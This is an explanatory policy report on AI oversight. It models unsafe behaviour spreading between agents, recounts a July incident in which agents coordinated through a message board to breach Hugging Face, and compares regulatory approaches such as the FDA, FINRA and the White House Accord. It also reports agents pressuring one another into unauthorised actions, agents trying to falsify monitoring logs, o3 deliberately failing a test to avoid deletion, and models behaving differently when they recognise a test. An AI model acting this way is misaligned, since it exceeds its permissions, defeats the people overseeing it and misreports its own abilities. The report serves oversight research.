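To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 20 scenarios on topics such as medical records, customer refunds and software releases. They tested how each model behaved on a normal task, when directly asked to do something harmful, and after exposure to another agent's unsafe behaviour. They counted harm only if the model carried out the forbidden action.

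| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The rates were 0–5 per cent on normal tasks and 40–95 per cent after exposure. The comparison with direct requests is more informative, because it shows that a model that usually refuses harmful requests may still go along with harmful behaviour that another agent has started. A developer who tested only direct requests could miss this weakness.

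Each percentage comes from only 20 runs. For Qwen, the difference between 90 and 95 per cent is one scenario. The result for DeepSeek is much stronger, since nine scenarios changed from harmless to harmful and none changed the other way. The runs on normal tasks can't show that first deviations are rare because, by the same reasoning as for drug trials, even 20 runs without harm are consistent with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent.

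The benchmark also provides little evidence about recovery. In a follow-up with only partial exposure, DeepSeek's model did no harm in 60 runs, but it never completed the task safely either. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. The model may have stalled without recognising that anything was wrong.

Wu and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an autonomous cascade, in which a deviation spreads from agent to agent without the researchers supplying it. They measured whether an exposed agent acts, but not how many others it would reach or whether those would pass the behaviour on, so their results give no value for R. If every agent that caused harm also passed the behaviour on, R would exceed 1 once each reached more than 2.5 others at a 40 per cent adoption rate, or slightly more than one other at 95 per cent. Whether agents in ordinary use have that many contacts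 will depend on the deployment.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that, in simulated populations, agents affected early passed unsafe behaviour on to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average, the reproduction number R, fell below 1 as unaffected agents ran out. With random mixing, spread at the early values of R would stop if roughly a quarter to just over half of the agents resisted the behaviour.

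### The July incident as an outbreak

The break-in at Hugging Face looks like an epidemic at first sight. METR traced the main message board to one agent, which asked for help with an impossible task on the evening of 8 July. More than 50 other agents found the board within a few hours, and hundreds later joined the attack.

| Quantity in the model | Evidence from July | Known or guessed |
|---|---|---|
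| First case | One agent set up the main board | Known for this board, though agents had used earlier ones |
| Agents exposed | About 1,200, out of tens of thousands launched | Known approximately |
| Adoption after exposure | Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack | Known for this group, guessed for other agents that saw the board |
| Contacts per affected agent | Messages that anyone on the board could read | Guessed |
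| Time to recovery | Many runs simply ended | Guessed |
| R | Counts of participants over time | Guessed |

R can't be calculated from the early growth alone, because the number of affected agents over time shows how fast a behaviour spreads but not how many steps it took. Suppose the behaviour spread from one agent to 50 in six hours. If each agent typically drew in the next after one hour, there were six steps and R was about 2. If each agent typically took three hours, there were two steps and R was about 7. METR matched many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so researchers with the full records might be able to reconstruct part of the chain of transmission.

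It is also unclear how much of the behaviour spread from agent to agent. In the London cholera outbreak of 1854, many people fell ill because they drank from the same pump, not because they met one another. The July board was partly a common source like the pump, since hundreds of agents read the same messages, though the agents also kept adding new ones. The impossible tasks were another shared cause, since they could lead agents to look for ways to cheat even without any messages.

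There is some direct evidence of adoption, however. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent had reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent proceeded. So contagion probably contributed, but nobody can yet say how much. Running the same tasks with and without contact between the agents would help separate the effect of contagion from that of the shared causes.

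The model fits the end of the attack poorly. It assumes a fixed population, but OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Activity then fell sharply on 12 July, mainly because many runs had ended, including those of all the coordinators that METR identified. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents deceive the scorer. Describing this decline as recovery in a briefing would suggest that the agents had corrected themselves, and for most of them there is no evidence of that.

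Monitoring lowers R only if somebody stops the affected agent or cuts its contacts after a case is detected. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, and Axios reported that staff let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If an affected agent would draw in 0.6 others an hour, someone must stop it within 100 minutes to keep R below 1. If staff use the full 30 minutes to check the alert, 70 minutes remain for the monitor to detect the problem and for someone to carry out the pause.

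### Where agents differ from patients

Unlike viruses, agents can choose whom to contact and what to tell them. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Others looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. This is far from random mixing, which the rule about how many agents must resist depends on. If R is 3 and two thirds of agents resist, each case causes one more on average when messages go out at random, but 2.4 more when agents learn who is receptive and send them 80 per cent of the messages.

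Resistance still protects the agents that have it, and some of them may do more than a vaccinated person could. OpenAI reports that some agents declined to join the attack and that some acted to stop transfers of private data. Monitoring is more vulnerable, because agents can try to falsify the records it depends on. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the logs and the power to intervene out of the monitored agents' reach. Isolation should carry over best from disease control to AI agents, but only if developers test it as they would test a defence against intruders. OpenAI's repairs in early July incidentally erased the previous message board, and agents had built a new one by 8 July.

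Another difference is that copies of one model share the same weaknesses, as in the monoculture calculation. Suppose R would be 3 without resistance, and training makes each agent resist 90 per cent of unsafe behaviours. If agents' failures were independent, nine in ten agents would resist any given behaviour and R would be 0.3. If the agents are all copies, they may all resist nine behaviours out of ten and all be vulnerable to the tenth, for which R is 3. The average R across behaviours is 0.3 in both cases, but only the copies can have a large outbreak. Resistance is therefore a less reliable defence for a group of copies, although a developer can correct every copy at once, which no vaccination campaign can do.

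Isolating agents works equally well whether or not they are alike. Monitoring does too, unless the monitor is another copy that misses the same problems. Similarity can even make monitoring more useful, because finding one affected agent warns a developer that all its copies are susceptible, and the developer could pause them before they show any symptoms. A doctor learns much less from one patient about who else is susceptible.

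Immunity may not last. In the model used by Wu and colleagues, an agent that has recovered can become susceptible again after a reset. If recovery gives no protection at all, an outbreak with R above 1 can persist and settle at a level where a share 1 − 1/R of the agents is affected, which is two thirds at R = 3. Spread still dies out if R stays below 1.

Restarting affected agents is therefore only a temporary remedy. Resistance acquired in training should last longer than one agent's recovery, but developers need to retest it whenever they release a new model. OpenAI is developing training that teaches its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but has not yet shown how much this lowers adoption. Isolation and monitoring still work after agents lose immunity, provided they are permanent. If a company relaxed them once an incident seemed over, the agents could be as susceptible as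 at the start.

Software can monitor agents' reasoning continuously at a tolerable cost. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the system's detection of similar behaviour.

The last difference is that a developer can decide which agents are able to communicate, whereas health agencies can rarely change who meets whom without measures as disruptive as lockdowns. If a developer divides 1,000 agents into 100 groups of ten with no links between the groups, an outbreak that starts with one agent cannot affect more than ten, even if R is very high. Isolation is therefore a stronger tool for agents than for people, and it doesn't require anyone to know R. A developer can also record every permitted message, which makes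 contacts much easier to trace than when patients have to remember whom they met.

Still, OpenAI had intended each July agent to work alone, so a diagram of permitted contacts does not show which contacts actually occur. Separation also limits collaboration, which is part of what developers are selling. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which defences against spread also impaired collaboration. Where agents need to cooperate, limiting spread depends more on resistance and monitoring.

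No developer controls the whole network once its agents interact with other companies' agents. If the two groups in the hypothetical example belonged to different companies, each company could truthfully report an R below 1 for its own agents. A regulator would have to measure the contacts between the groups to discover that the combined R was above 1.

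## How governments have borrowed models from other risks

Hardly any government has the powers a regulator would need to measure contacts between two companies' AI agents. Officials who want new powers often ask for a version of something that already works elsewhere, such as a carbon tax, a quarantine or a drug regulator, but they seldom get all of it. Governments borrowed models for climate change and computer security before AI, and both times the hardest parts to copy were those that forced somebody to change.

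### Climate change

The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006, called climate change "the greatest and widest-ranging market failure ever seen", because people who emit greenhouse gases don't pay for the damage. It gave finance ministries a comparison they could act on, estimating that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5 per cent of world output every year, while cutting emissions would cost about 1 per cent.

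Much of the argument that followed was about the discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future harm. At 1.4 per cent a year, close to Stern's rate, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $250,000 today. At 4 per cent, nearer to the return on ordinary investments, it counts as about $20,000. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected in 2007 that Stern's case for immediate deep cuts in emissions depended on choosing a low rate.

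Governments accepted the economic diagnosis of climate change more readily than they accepted a price on emissions. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set legal limits on emissions instead of charging for each tonne. By 2025, according to the World Bank, carbon taxes and trading schemes covered about 28 per cent of global emissions. US government estimates of the damage from one tonne of carbon dioxide ranged from less than $10 under the first Trump administration to $190 under Biden.

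In September 2015, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, gave central banks a way to describe climate change as a financial risk. In a speech at the insurance market Lloyd's of London, he described three ways it could hurt financial firms. Storms and floods destroy insured property, victims may sue the companies they blame, and a sudden change in policy or technology could make coal mines and oil fields worthless. He also pointed out that financial-stability authorities look only about ten years ahead, and most of the damage would come long after that.

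Within ten weeks the FSB had set up a task force on disclosure. In 2017 the task force recommended that companies publish how they manage climate risk and how their business would fare under different amounts of warming. Britain made such reports compulsory for more than 1,300 large companies in 2022. The Bank of England also ran a climate stress test, in which banks and insurers that responded badly lost 10 to 15 per cent of their annual profits on average. The European Central Bank ran another and found that about 60 per cent of the banks had no framework for running their own. A weak result in an ordinary stress test can raise a bank's capital requirements, but neither central bank used the climate results directly to set them.

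Even these limited measures did not last in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 but suspended it a month later because of lawsuits. A year after adopting the rule, under a new president, the SEC voted to stop defending it in court. The Federal Reserve tested climate scenarios with six banks in 2023, but left the central banks' climate network in January 2025, saying that the network's work had grown beyond the Fed's legal mandate. Carney's approach had let central banks act without a new law, so later leaders could also stop without one. It also tied every measure to the safety of banks, so opponents could easily challenge a measure by asking whether it made banks safer.

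### Computer security

Scott Charney, a Microsoft executive, proposed a public-health model for the internet in *Collective Defense* (2010). Criminals infect home computers and use them to attack other people, so one owner's carelessness endangers strangers, much as an untreated infection does. Charney wanted computers to present a "health certificate" when they connected, showing that they had current updates and no known infection. Internet providers would help owners clean an infected machine and, if necessary, disconnect it. He recognised that somebody with a blocked computer might be unable to call the emergency services.

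In *Doctrine for Cybersecurity* (2011), Deirdre Mulligan and Fred Schneider based a theory of cybersecurity on public health. They argued that network security, like a population's health, is a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Earlier policies had mostly tried to prevent every flaw or to deter attackers. Mulligan and Schneider thought some insecurity would always remain, and wanted governments to manage it through surveillance, software updates, isolation and more variety among systems.

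Internet providers adopted the mildest part of the public health model. Under voluntary codes in Australia from 2010 and the United States from 2012, they agreed to look for customers with infected devices and notify them. An experiment with a Dutch provider, published by Orçun Çetin and colleagues in 2019, suggests that notification alone is not enough. Customers who received only an email cleaned their devices no more often than customers who heard nothing. When the provider quarantined infected customers, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within two weeks.

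A provider that cuts off a customer has to deal with the complaint and may lose the account, while the benefit goes to strangers. The externality that justified the public-health model therefore also explains why providers didn't voluntarily adopt the effective part of it. Health checks did become common inside company networks, where one owner pays for the check and gets the benefit. Surveillance came later, when Congress passed an act in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, though the agency in charge missed its deadline for the detailed rules.

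### Extinction, pandemics and the atom

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers. The statement compares how much attention the three dangers deserve, but does not cover how AI would kill people, how likely that is or what anyone should do. Because it was so short, people who disagreed about these questions could sign it, but an official could not use it to choose between the methods of a health agency and those of an arms inspector.

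In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the following month that he favoured the idea.

The IAEA's inspectors count nuclear material. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and check that no such amount has gone missing. The specialised chips needed to train AI are a partial equivalent, and inspectors could count those too. But anyone who holds a finished model can copy it without anything going missing. The politics would also differ, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes full inspections on countries without nuclear weapons and largely exempts the five it recognises as nuclear powers. America and China, which have most of the frontier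 AI developers, are among those five, so they would have to accept inspections for AI that they largely avoid for nuclear weapons.

Governments have borrowed international meetings and expert advice from their handling of other risks. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and an international panel of scientists began to write regular reports, an arrangement closer to climate science than to arms control. No agency received the right to inspect a developer in another country.

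### The rise and fall of "an FDA for AI"

People also compared AI oversight with drug approval in 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-style safety review to a Senate committee. The comparison reached the White House in 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. According to WTOP News' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model's apparent ability to find security flaws. By 4 May the administration was considering a review of new models before release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, noted that a bad result would not necessarily stop a release.

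At around the same time, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, publicly likened the plan to the FDA. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May with AI executives present. Overnight, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, each spoke to him, and he called off the ceremony, saying the order "could have been a blocker".

*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) finds little in common between the leaked draft and the FDA, the agency Hassett had invoked. Trump signed an order similar to the draft on 2 June. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports that the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, and that industry executives had wanted about two weeks, although OpenAI had supported the original version.

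| | FDA approval of a new drug | Draft of May 2026 | Order of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company submit its product? | Yes | No | No |
| Time for review | About ten months for a standard application | 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Can the agency refuse? | Yes | No | No |
| Who evaluates | A civilian agency | Mainly the National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA's director decides which models the process covers |
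| Can the public see the reasons? | Mostly | No, evaluations are classified | No, the benchmarks are classified |

Both texts kept the idea that the government should see a product before the public does, but dropped the company's duty to prove anything, which is the central mechanism of drug approval. Lennett (2026) points out in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that both also explicitly rule out a mandatory licence. The June order, reprinted in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

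The government's next actions looked more like licensing than the order did. Later in June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for a time, and OpenAI made significant changes to GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request before releasing it. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which carries a disclaimer that it is not OpenAI's view, a former White House staffer argues that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. The government had in effect gained the FDA's power to refuse approval, but without the published criteria, appeals and act of Congress that accompany that power in medicine.

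A few weeks later, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said in an interview, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). He objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". The two companies that had just had to change their plans might have been unsure what kind of oversight they faced. On 4 August the largest developers met officials at the White House to clear up the confusion. The rules stayed private, which annoyed smaller AI companies (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

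### The FINRA proposal

By then the administration was looking at another model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI based on FINRA. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped to develop. The report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), says the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyber-attacks and AI companies tired of improvised rules.

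FINRA is a private, non-profit body that regulates American stockbrokers. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and it has a little over 3,000 member firms, whose fees fund it. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and licenses individual brokers. It can fine, suspend or expel firms that break the rules, and expulsion generally puts a firm out of business.

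The SEC must approve FINRA's rules after public comment, hears appeals against its penalties, and can inspect FINRA or remove its directors. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion, because a private body may not make the final decision about who can stay in business. So FINRA's "self-regulation" depends on compulsory membership and a government agency that can overrule it.

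Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that participation would start as voluntary and become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had proved effective. The plan would then have FINRA's most important feature, mandatory participation. An executive order probably couldn't impose this requirement, because companies need no federal permission to release a model, so Congress would have to create it.

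AI developers would fund the body, as brokers fund FINRA, but far fewer companies would share the bill. If fees were equal, each FINRA member would provide about 0.03 per cent of the budget, while each of six AI developers would provide 17 per cent. FINRA's biggest members pay much more than average, but a body with six paying members would still find it hard to expel one.

Sanctions might also work less well on AI developers than on brokers. An expelled broker loses its customers immediately, but an AI developer barred from releasing a model could still use it internally, and the July break-in began during internal use. FINRA's oversight had a similar gap. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business, which FINRA did not regulate.

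FINRA also checks conduct against settled rules, such as whether a broker recommended a suitable investment. The Council on Foreign Relations writers, who include former officials of the NSA and the federal standards institute, see no settled science for assessing frontier models. They also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. FINRA has never had this problem because its examinations don't uncover national security secrets.

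Trump administration officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation for AI, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Nobody outside the administration knows how the organisation would have worked. Bloomberg reported that the funding, the tests and the SEC's role were all unclear. The line of authority is also uncertain, although Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, says the body would have reported to a Treasury official.

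### Does self-regulation work?

Supporters of self-regulation start from the shortage of expertise. Hatheway, who opposes self-regulation, reports that companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs. A government agency would struggle to match the salaries these companies pay, but an industry body could match them, and it could also revise its tests without waiting for Congress.

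Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues on more political grounds against giving a regulator the power to block models. He writes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, and so could use that power himself, perhaps to punish a company he dislikes. Gadinis would instead have a board write standards for AI developers and independent auditors check that developers followed them. He would base it on the board that writes international accounting standards. The accounting profession set up the accounting board's predecessor in 1973, but since 2001 members have worked full-time and given up their ties to firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

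Opponents reply that evaluators tend to be lenient with whoever pays them. The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which before 2008 took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. It would let the industry pay for testing equipment but not for writing the standards. Evaluators today also need the developer's permission for most access to models, and a developer that disliked the last report can refuse access to its next release.

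Self-regulation has had mixed results in other industries. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its teams inspect and rate plants, and a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance premium. The institute is widely credited with making plants safer. American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable firms that hadn't joined. At the time, the programme had no penalties or outside checks.

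The nuclear institute had a government regulator behind it as well as the insurers. For years it pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve its management, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been asleep on duty, and the company's leadership changed within about a year. Peer pressure probably works best when a company knows somebody else can close it down. By that standard, a FINRA for AI with real SEC powers would be worth having, but a club of developers would achieve little.

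### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose a model closer to the club. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page document is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

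Each company promises four layers of oversight. It will run internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. The controls must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They apply during training as well as deployment, so the Accord, as written, covers research models like the one behind most of the July agents.

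The four layers closely resemble the way large American companies check their accounts. Congress strengthened that system in 2002, after the Enron fraud. Managers assess their financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the results, and an independent committee of the board supervises the auditors. But the Accord lacks that system's common standards for auditors, public board to inspect audit firms, and possible prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names neither a common auditor nor a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings.

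| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers serving the public | Voluntary at first, later a condition of US deployment | Six companies that chose to sign |
| Funding | Fees from members | Industry | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with SEC approval | A standards body working with federal agencies | The companies |
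| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | None |
| Government oversight | SEC | Federal government, in a form not yet settled | A task force without stated powers to punish |

Two auditors have complained about the missing standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary in Federal News Network, warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both writers work for firms that stand to gain from strict audit rules, but the worry is reasonable, because a developer that may choose both the auditor and the test has an incentive to pick a lenient auditor and an easy test.

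Some pressure has followed. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House also wanted it to hold regulation back. The force began work in mid-October by telling AI companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The FTC can sue companies for deceiving the public, so it might be able to sue a signatory that broke its published promises, although nobody has tested this.

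The force and the signatories met on 3 December and agreed dates. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the main ones. By the end of December each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By the end of January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and its board committee should aim to meet. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they settle the standards the auditors might use.

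Binding rules are coming from elsewhere. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sponsor of a congressional bill, the FRONTIER Act, is adding wider incident reporting to it, as well as audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The Accord itself says that turning its steps into law may make sense in time.

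### Did the analogies make a difference?

It is hard to tell afterwards whether an analogy shaped a policy or was a convenient name for something officials had already decided to do. This is true even of Carney's speech, because G20 finance ministers had asked the FSB to look into climate risk five months before he gave it.

The FDA comparison seems to have given the review plan little more than a name. Alarm about Mythos led to the plan, and intelligence agencies, which have no part in drug approval, were central to it from the first reports. Hassett's remark added no duty or power that appears in either text. Krishnan's rejection of the phrase didn't remove any either, since the government had just held up two companies' models. Executives who lobbied Trump objected to the length of the review and the chance that it might become compulsory, and they would have done so whatever Hassett had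 called it.

The comparison may still have influenced policy by provoking opposition. Görgen writes that officials rewrote the May draft to forbid mandatory licensing, and that Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's remark inside the administration. If the officials rewrote the draft because of the remark, the phrase "FDA for AI" helped produce the clause against licensing. But the published accounts don't show whether the remark came before the rewrite, and Sacks had his own reasons to oppose licensing.

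There is better evidence that the financial models influenced design. The reported plan would have put AI safety under the SEC, an agency that protects investors and has no particular knowledge of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies at the time. It is hard to see why anybody would choose the SEC except that FINRA reports to it. The Accord's board committees and external auditors are also standard in corporate finance, and an arms-control expert or an epidemiologist would probably not have suggested them. Bessent ran a hedge fund before joining the Treasury, and Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who helps to lead the new force, used to chair the SEC. People with that background may well have chosen these arrangements without needing an analogy to persuade them.

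Financial models seem to have influenced the form of the oversight, while lobbying and the fear of losing to China had more to do with whether it was compulsory. Dated drafts of the May order and the FINRA plan would test this. These drafts may still become public, because WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new congressional majorities to demand documents about the administration's handling of AI.

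## What the three vocabularies leave out

The auditors that the White House Accord's signatories have promised to hire will have to rely largely on tests. A company's ledger does not change when an auditor opens it, but a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Economics, finance and medicine each have a term for something similar to this evaluation awareness, but none of those terms covers the whole finding.

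### The evidence on evaluation awareness

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly. Evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one experimental training run, a figure specific to that run. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), covert behaviour in the study increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. The training had reduced covert behaviour in tests, but part of the improvement seems to have depended on the models recognising the tests.

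O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a case from the same collaboration. OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test that contained a hidden note threatening high-scoring models with deletion. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted answers that earned a failing score. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The case shows that a model can sandbag when a test gives it a reason to, but not how often models do so.

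Reports from 2026 suggest that models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. It scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within months.

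A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, or may consider it without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore measures prompted and unprompted awareness separately. O'Brien cites its results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified 80 per cent of evaluations, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed awareness in 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. An official who saw only the disclosure figures would think the problem was disappearing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of awareness in open models are only weakly correlated, so no single percentage can describe a model's awareness.

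It is less clear how awareness affects behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether agents respected warnings, and the gap was between 10 and 37 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the purpose of the test succeeded 61 per cent of the time, but those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 23 per cent, perhaps because they took the genuine warnings for tricks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose did.

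Other results point the other way. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39 per cent of the rest. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of runs instead of 34 per cent, whereas the previous version hardly changed. peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

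*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) advises more caution. A model may recognise a well-known test simply because it appeared in the training data. The paper also repeats a warning that researchers may be reading human-like strategy into AI systems, as some did with apes that learned signs in the 1970s. Briefing writers can safely say that many frontier models can distinguish tests from real use, but they shouldn't say that a particular result is too good or too bad unless somebody has compared the model's behaviour in both settings.

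### Emissions tests and reporting dates

An economist would treat evaluation awareness as a problem of hidden information, or information asymmetry. The best-known parallel is Volkswagen, which the US Environmental Protection Agency accused in September 2015 of installing software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and the EU later added road tests to its rules.

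The Volkswagen comparison is a one-sentence way to explain to a minister why a good test result can be worthless. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software and knew what it did, so the government could punish the company for lying. A developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests, because nobody wrote that behaviour into it. In that case, requiring the developer to disclose what it knows would not reveal the behaviour. The comparison also suggests that test errors always make the product look better than it is, which Hsu and Arnesen's results contradict.

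Bank supervisors call a similar problem window dressing. Suppose a bank has $4 of its own funds and $100 of assets, so its leverage is 25. If it sells $20 of assets just before the end of the quarter, repays debt with the money and reverses both transactions a few days later, its published leverage is 20. Lehman Brothers used transactions of this kind to remove about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of a quarter in 2008. One remedy is to make banks report their average daily leverage for the quarter.

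Averaging works for leverage because a bank has a balance sheet every day and the supervisor cares about the average. It would not work for AI tests, because an average can hide a difference between behaviour in tests and in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always shows a certain behaviour in tests and never in real use, while the other shows it half the time in both. If half the observations come from tests, both models average 50 per cent, even though only the first behaves differently when tested. An evaluator therefore has to compare behaviour in tests directly with behaviour in real use.

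*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks under test arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model could therefore reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested, however realistic the setting. This limits the comparison with banks, because a model's behavior in ordinary use may reveal little about what it would do in a crisis, while a bank's ordinary operations are informative about its leverage.

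### Evaluation awareness as a false negative

In medical terms, an unsafe model that passes a safety test is a false negative. This comparison is useful because the effect can be calculated.

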